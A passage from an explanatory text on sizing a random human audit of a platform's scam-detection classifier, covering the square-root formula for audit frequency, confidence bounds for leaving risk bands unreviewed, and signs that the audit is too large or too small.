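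The frequency of new problems is a guess, but errors in it matter less because the formula uses its square root. A platform that expected one problem a year would audit 55 items a day. If problems actually appeared every 100 days, its combined cost would be about 21 percent higher than necessary. The formula also assumes that only the audit can reveal a problem. If users would report the scam within two days anyway, the audit is worth much less.

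A new classifier needs more checks at the start. If we apply KL-PBD's bound to a year of items in the five-band example and ignore the queue, we need about 700 reviews to establish that band E should go unreviewed, and about 4,300 for band D, which is much closer to the 3.3 percent cut-off. The platform can spread these reviews over the first weeks and then reduce the audit to its permanent level.

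At the best value of n, the audit costs as much as the problems it hasn't discovered yet, about 209 a day each in this example. The platform can therefore check its choice of n each year by comparing the cost of the audit with the total cost of the problems it found, counted up to their discovery. If the problems cost much more, the audit is too small. It is probably also too small if users or journalists keep finding problems first, or if the upper bound for an unreviewed band is still above the cut-off for review.

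The audit may be too large if its burden far exceeds the harm the problems caused. One month with few problems is weak evidence of that, because serious problems are rare. A clearer sign is that band B items wait for hours while reviewers keep labelling samples from a band whose upper bound has long been far below the cut-off. Before shrinking the audit, the platform should check whether those labels would be more useful in another band, such as the automatically blocked items in band A.
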